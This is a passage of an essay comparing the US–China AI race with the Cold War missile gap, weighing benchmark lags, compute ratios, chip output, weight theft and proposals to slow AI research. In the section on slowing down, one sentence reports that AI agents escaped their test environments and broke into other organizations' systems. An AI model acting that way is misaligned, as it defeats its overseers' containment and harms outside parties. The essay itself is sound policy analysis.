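These articles reject the idea of a rivalry, but they don't reject the earlier boast that R1 put China in the lead. Liu and Widder report that Xinhua made this boast in February 2025, when it celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere". The articles' claim that Chinese technology is a gift to the world is also open to doubt. On 17 July President Xi Jinping promised to encourage open-source AI, but a week later Uren reported that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese models.

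The Chinese government has a practical reason to dislike the label "Sputnik moment". Khrushchev wanted Americans to overrate his missiles because their fear gave him leverage in the dispute over Berlin. China's AI companies still use American chips and sell to American customers, and they could lose both if officials in Washington became alarmed.

### Overreaction or repricing

Some of the selling on 27 January 2025 was an overreaction by investors who thought $5.6 million was the full cost of a leading model. They would probably have sold less had they known it was not. Others sold because Nvidia's customers faced a new competitor, which was ordinary repricing. Nobody can tell from the price how much of the fall came from each group. The overreaction was easier to reverse than a government's construction of hundreds of missiles, because investors could buy the shares back.

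The market falls of July 2026 look more like ordinary repricing. Investors had several reasons to sell besides K3, and they were right that a strong open-weight model could force other companies to cut prices.

The H20 restriction comes closest to a government overreaction in either episode. It cost Nvidia about $4.5 billion, mostly in unsold stock, and lasted only three months. But DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, and officials had wanted the restriction before R1 was released, so better information about DeepSeek's costs might not have changed their decision. Stargate came too early to be a reaction.

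It is still disputed whether Moonshot copied Fable on the scale that Kratsios alleged. If it did, the proposed sanctions might be a proportionate response to theft. Otherwise they would be an overreaction, even if K3 were as good as its admirers said.

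## Whether matching AI models would mean matching national power

In October 2026 Moonshot followed Kimi K3 with K3.1 Pro, a stronger model that came very close to visible AI parity, meaning that a rival's model publicly matches the leader's on tests. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points, compared with 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, and it cost twice as much to use.

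An AI model is one component of a country's power, as a rocket was in 1957. How much it adds depends on how many copies the country can run, how quickly it can build the next model, and what its companies and armed forces do with it. The best available estimates put China much further behind on the first two than it is on test scores.

### What the public tests show

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured in days how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337 points on an index designed for comparisons over time, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score at the start of September. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

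The 93-day lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at release and Kimi K3 was 95, so Chinese labs seem to be catching up. But Meta's Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind in 2024, and a handful of releases is weak evidence of a trend. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind in December, so China leads in this one category.

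The lag is longer on other tests. The research group Epoch AI found that open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, which matters more to governments, down from six to ten through most of 2025. A lab that tuned its models to well-known public tests would do worse on other tests, but a lab could also lag in cybersecurity because it had put less work into its models' hacking ability.

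All these figures compare models that outsiders can use. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and this could be true in either country.

### What lies behind the models

Compute is probably the easiest of the less visible quantities to estimate. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much compute as China.

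Current chip production is even more unequal. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. They estimate that the chips Nvidia makes will have roughly 25 times the total computing power of Huawei's. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030, because American export controls keep the machines for making the densest chips out of China. The two countries' total compute is less unequal, probably because China also has Nvidia chips and because Nvidia sells to the whole world.

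Smuggling could raise Huawei's output of AI chips, but not enough to match Nvidia's. Epoch AI considered a case in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, as China can supply domestically in 2028. Huawei's output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Satellite images give a similar result for individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units, calculated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers could draw. Vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fans suggested that the buildings were in use. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips were there from estimates of Huawei's sales, and estimated that the site had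 the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a common unit. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

This method is not very precise. Its 90% range runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. Even the top of the range is far below parity, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will not reach 141,000 until early 2028.

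| What is compared | American lead | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best closed model and best Chinese open-weight model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Closed and open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Closed and open-weight models in cybersecurity | 4–7 months | AISI |
| AI compute in each country | About 9 to 1 | Parrack |
| Computing power of chips made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | About 25 to 1 | Somala and Bye |
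| Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 to 1 | Cottier and Bye |

Compute is only one part of a country's strength in AI, and China is ahead in some of the others. Yew and Wen's *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (2026) describes a huge expansion of China's electricity supply, which could partly make up for less efficient chips. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* argues that China may be years ahead in putting AI to use and in public trust. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers are competing on things other than the most advanced model, partly because they lack chips. Someone who counted only chips could therefore underrate China, much as people who counted only ICBMs overrated the Soviet Union.

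### What a three-month lag is worth

A lag in months and a ratio of computers are in different units, but falling costs give a rough way to convert one into the other. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If so, a model that is m months behind needs

13^(m/12)

times as much compute to do the same work. For three months this is 13^0.25, or about 1.9.

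The United States can do about 17 times as much AI work as China, because it has nine times the compute and its models use that compute 1.9 times as efficiently. If Chinese models caught up completely, the ratio would fall from 17 to nine, which would be a real gain for China but would leave most of the gap. At this rate of progress, China's models would have to lag by about ten months for the lag to matter as much as the nine-to-one difference in compute.

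The example makes several assumptions. The 13-fold fall is in price, and some of it probably comes from cheaper chips or lower profit margins rather than from models that need less computation. The table shows the result if the computation needed falls only fourfold a year.

| Lag | Extra compute needed if costs fall 13-fold a year | Extra compute needed if they fall fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
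| 4 months | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
| 6 months | 3.6 times | 2.0 times |
| 7 months | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 10 months | 8.5 times | 3.2 times |

The example also assumes that costs fall smoothly, that Chinese labs get the same savings three months later, and that the lag between public models is the true lag. If American labs have private models that extend their lead to six months, the lead is equivalent to having 3.6 times the compute.

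The most doubtful assumption is that extra compute can make up for a weaker model. This is reasonable for routine work such as writing ordinary software, but the older model may be unable to do some tasks however much compute it uses. If the newest model can find a kind of security flaw that its predecessor always misses, a country with only the older model can't make up the difference by running more copies of it, at least until that country develops a comparable model.

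A good objection to giving compute so much weight is that Chinese models have stayed close to American ones even though China has only a ninth of the compute. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the gap was once estimated at 12 to 14 months and has narrowed to two or three months, despite export controls.

Much of this is because repeating a result takes less compute than achieving it first. The compute needed falls 13-fold a year, so a country with a ninth of the leader's compute could repeat its work after about ten months. Individual labs are less unequal than countries. According to Parrack, one leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which would imply a lag of about six months. That is within the range AISI found in cybersecurity, but Chinese labs are doing better on general tests than this calculation predicts.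 They may be more efficient, or may be learning from American models through distillation.

### A leaked or stolen model

Another country could match American models overnight by stealing them. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) argues that American labs are too insecure to keep their models from a determined government, and points out that a small security company broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts. Parrack is much more optimistic about the American position, but also calls the lead in models "functionally illusory" if other countries can copy the models.

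By the reasoning above, if China stole the weights of the best American model, it would eliminate the factor of 1.9 but not the factor of nine. It could run the stolen model, but only about a ninth as many copies as the United States could. It would also lack some of what the lab used to make the model, such as training data, software and staff who remember which experiments failed.

The United States would then start to pull ahead again. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast when both sides have equally good AI. (This is roughly the square root of 3.5, and its match with the earlier 1.9 is a coincidence.) In t months, the thief would make as much progress as the American lab makes in t/1.9 months, so its lag would be

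t × (1 − 1/1.9) ≈ 0.47t.

Security would still be valuable after one theft, because the American lab could rebuild a three-month lead in a little over six months if nobody stole its next model too.

Harjas is most worried about the theft of an automated researcher, a model that can do AI research better than people. Its weights would give the thief much of the ability to improve on it. The calculation already covers this case because it gives both sides equally good AI. But American labs would then have no lead to use for safety work in the first months, when they might need it most.

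Some dangers hardly depend on how many copies of a model are running. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. A group with one rack of computers could do that. In the Stanford FSI discussion *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said that distillation leaves the copier six to nine months behind, but that even a copier that far behind becomes a concern once models pass certain levels of ability. In CNAS (2026), Daniel Remler therefore argues that officials should measure the absolute risk from Chinese systems and stop thinking of a race.

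Parrack answers that with nine times the compute, the United States could field several AI defenders for every attacker. This may work for guarding networks, but it would not have helped the Firefox users, who were exposed because the finished fix hadn't reached them yet.

### Whether a lost lead could be recovered

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who say China will win if America slows down have misread Beijing's capabilities. The figures for chips and data centres are good evidence for Vagle's view. In 1958, by contrast, analysts trying to count Soviet missiles had almost no evidence to work from.

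Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, thinks AI is more dangerous than missiles in one important respect. In a podcast interview quoted in Thiessen's *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026), he said that a country behind in AI might find it "impossible" to "ever catch up", because a better model helps to build the next one. Thiessen contrasts this with ICBMs, where a country that had fallen behind could simply build more.

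Brose's argument is partly right. Suppose two countries have equal compute and equally good researchers, and one is three months ahead. If the second follows the same path, it will stay three months behind, however much AI speeds up the work.

Those three months are now worth about 1.9 times the compute, but their value can grow. If progress became 3.4 times as fast, they would be worth nine times the compute, which would cancel the whole American advantage if China were ahead. If progress became ten times as fast, they would be worth about 600 times the compute. Brose's warning therefore depends on how much AI will accelerate AI research, which nobody knows.

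The argument is weaker when the country that falls behind has more compute. If a Chinese lab were three months ahead but an American lab did research 1.9 times as fast, the American lab would close the gap by 0.9 months every month and catch up in a little over three months. More compute would let the United States recover a lead, much as Thiessen says more factories would have done with missiles. The effort to catch up would fail if China gained a decisive advantage in those three months or used them to get far more compute.

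People who study China and nuclear weapons tend to doubt that a lead in AI could let one country disarm another. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects a Chinese superintelligence to be able to disable American cyber and nuclear forces. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to believe. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, likewise asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering. AI, like missiles, could outweigh every other component of national power if it could disarm the other side. For AI this is still conjecture, whereas the effect of a hydrogen bomb on an airfield was already well understood in 1957.

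The early history of the atomic bomb also suggests that a country can match a rival's technology long before it matches the rival's power. The American monopoly lasted only four years, as the Asia Society notes. In a passage quoted by the Lowy Institute, the writer Dan Wang argues that Chinese labs would probably follow just as closely behind an American superintelligence, so the United States would have a monopoly only if its advantage were immediately decisive. But after testing its first bomb in 1949, the Soviet Union took decades to match the American arsenal. Eight years after the test, it had a tenth as many warheads as the United States, which is close to the ratio of Chinese to American AI compute today.

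### Where the comparison with missiles breaks down

Outsiders can test K3.1 Pro, as they did R1 and K3, so mistakes about it should be easier to correct than mistakes about missiles were.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will stop being freely downloadable. Outsiders could still test a closed model over the internet if its maker sold access, but they could not test one that a government kept for itself. Visible parity would then be a worse guide to the true balance. A country could look stronger than it was by showing off a model trained to do well on tests, or weaker by hiding one that was far better than anything on sale.

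Compute is hard to hide but hard to count exactly. Satellites can photograph cooling towers as Corona photographed launch sites, but a launcher had only one purpose. A data centre might be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or look for weaknesses in a foreign power grid, and these uses look much the same from above. Chinese companies can also use computers in other countries, which a survey of Chinese sites would miss.

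Military use is the hardest to measure. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months is practically meaningless to armed forces, because they need years to turn a new technology into an advantage in battle. This is probably true of weapons and tactics, but cyberattacks may be an exception, since an agency that already breaks into foreign networks could start using a better model within days. In either case, the country with the better model may not be the one that makes better use of AI, and test scores don't measure how well a country uses it.

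Companies also hold the best information, and many of them benefit when people are alarmed. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling President Trump that America must win the "AI War". Brose's company sells AI systems for defence. These companies are in roughly the position Convair was in during the missile gap, and their warnings may well be sincere.

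But companies' interests differ more than they did in the 1950s. Nvidia wants to sell chips to China and benefits when officials are calm about it. Labs that sell closed models have a reason to exaggerate the danger of Chinese ones, and companies that build products on cheap open models have a reason to downplay it. Independent groups such as Epoch AI are useful partly because they publish their methods. A reader who distrusts the 81,000 figure for Horinger can check the assumptions about cooling, whereas senators in 1960 could not check the assumptions behind the missile estimates.

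### What the dispute means for slowing down

The argument about China has become an argument about safety. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into other organizations' systems, several heads of AI companies called for "pacing". Parrack defines this as deliberately running AI research below its top speed, for example by limiting the compute labs use for it, while continuing to use existing models. Thiessen opposes slowing down because he thinks it would give Beijing the advantage.

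Parrack assumes that pacing would be good for safety and asks whether the United States could do it without falling behind China. By his figures, a leading American lab could cut its research compute to 29% of the present level and match the research speed of its Chinese counterpart, as long as both had equally good AI. If it kept twice the counterpart's compute, or 57% of its present level, it would do research about 1.4 times as fast as the counterpart. It could use the rest for safety, security or serving customers.

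He also argues that a lead in compute would matter even if research stalled. If China put half of its one unit of compute into research, it would have half a unit left for using AI. The United States, with nine units, could do the same amount of research and have 8.5 left, 17 times as much. If three American labs each did that research separately, the ratio would be 15. He suggests that pacing might slow development only slightly, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

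Parrack's case has weak points, several of which he raises himself. China could pool its compute in one project while American companies kept competing with each other. If one American lab has 3.5 times the compute of one Chinese lab, four such Chinese labs together would have slightly more than the American lab. Rival companies with different chips and software would find pooling difficult, but a sufficiently frightened government might insist on it.

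Export controls could also fail, or the United States could relax them. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 does about as much computation as an H100, so the sale would add the computing power of about 37 Horingers. It would change the balance far more than another good Moonshot model, though it would probably get less attention.

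Others think American restraint would be safe only if China joined in. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says that a country thinking about pacing must get serious about reciprocal Chinese restraint. There are some signs that this is possible. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Trump said in November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", and that the Communist Party's theory journal had just warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. But China's account of the meeting gave few details, and the journal did not call for slowing down. The same post describes Chinese lab leaders openly discussing AI that improves itself, and one company, Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

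Countries would need a way to verify any agreement. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, a RAND strategy paper recommends building tools to verify possible agreements and to see what AI systems and compute other countries have. In 1972 the superpowers could freeze their launcher numbers because each could count the other's launchers from space. A limit on research compute would be harder to police because inspectors would need to know both how many chips there were and what they were doing.

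The missile gap is a good reason to doubt that one strong Chinese model means America can't slow down. Whether America should slow down depends instead on whether that would make AI safer. Harjas also favors slowing down, but he is much more pessimistic about the balance of power, arguing that racing ahead is pointless while China can steal the result. If he is right about security, faster American research might mostly benefit China.

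### How to tell a real shift from an apparent one

A Chinese model is likely to match an American one whether the American compute advantage is nine to one or three to one, so a match is weak evidence for either ratio. Better evidence would be something much more likely to happen if the balance has changed than if it hasn't.

| Evidence | Consistent with an apparent shift | Sign of a real shift | Late 2026 |
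|---|---|---|---|
| New models | Matching a public American model weeks or months later | Repeatedly being first with new abilities | K3.1 Pro about two months behind at release |
| Range of abilities | High scores mainly on well-known tests | Equally short lags on private tests and in cybersecurity | Four to seven months behind in cybersecurity |
| Dependence on American models | Progress slows when access is cut off | Progress continues without access | Disputed |
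| Compute | One or two impressive sites | A national ratio well below nine to one | About nine to one |
| Chip supply | Small amounts of smuggling | Huawei closing on Nvidia, or imports of millions of chips | Huawei's output about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's |
| Use | Announcements and pilot projects | Higher output in industry, trained military units | China perhaps ahead in civilian use; military use largely unknown |

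Some of these tests can mislead. Short lags are easier to achieve when the leader is progressing slowly. The test of first place works only for models that labs release, so a long period without a Chinese first could mean that Chinese labs are behind or that they have stopped releasing models. Dependence on American models is hard to test because labs rarely cut off access completely. But if a closed American model stayed ahead for a year while others caught up with its publicly available rivals, that would suggest that copying had mattered a lot.

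Chip supply is probably the most useful early sign, because factories and data centres take years to build and several groups can estimate their output independently. A fall in the compute ratio to about four to one would be significant, since an advantage of that size equals a lead of only six or seven months at the present rate of progress. But if AI starts to speed up AI research several times over, the most important number will be the lag between the two sides' best private models, which is also the hardest for outsiders to measure.
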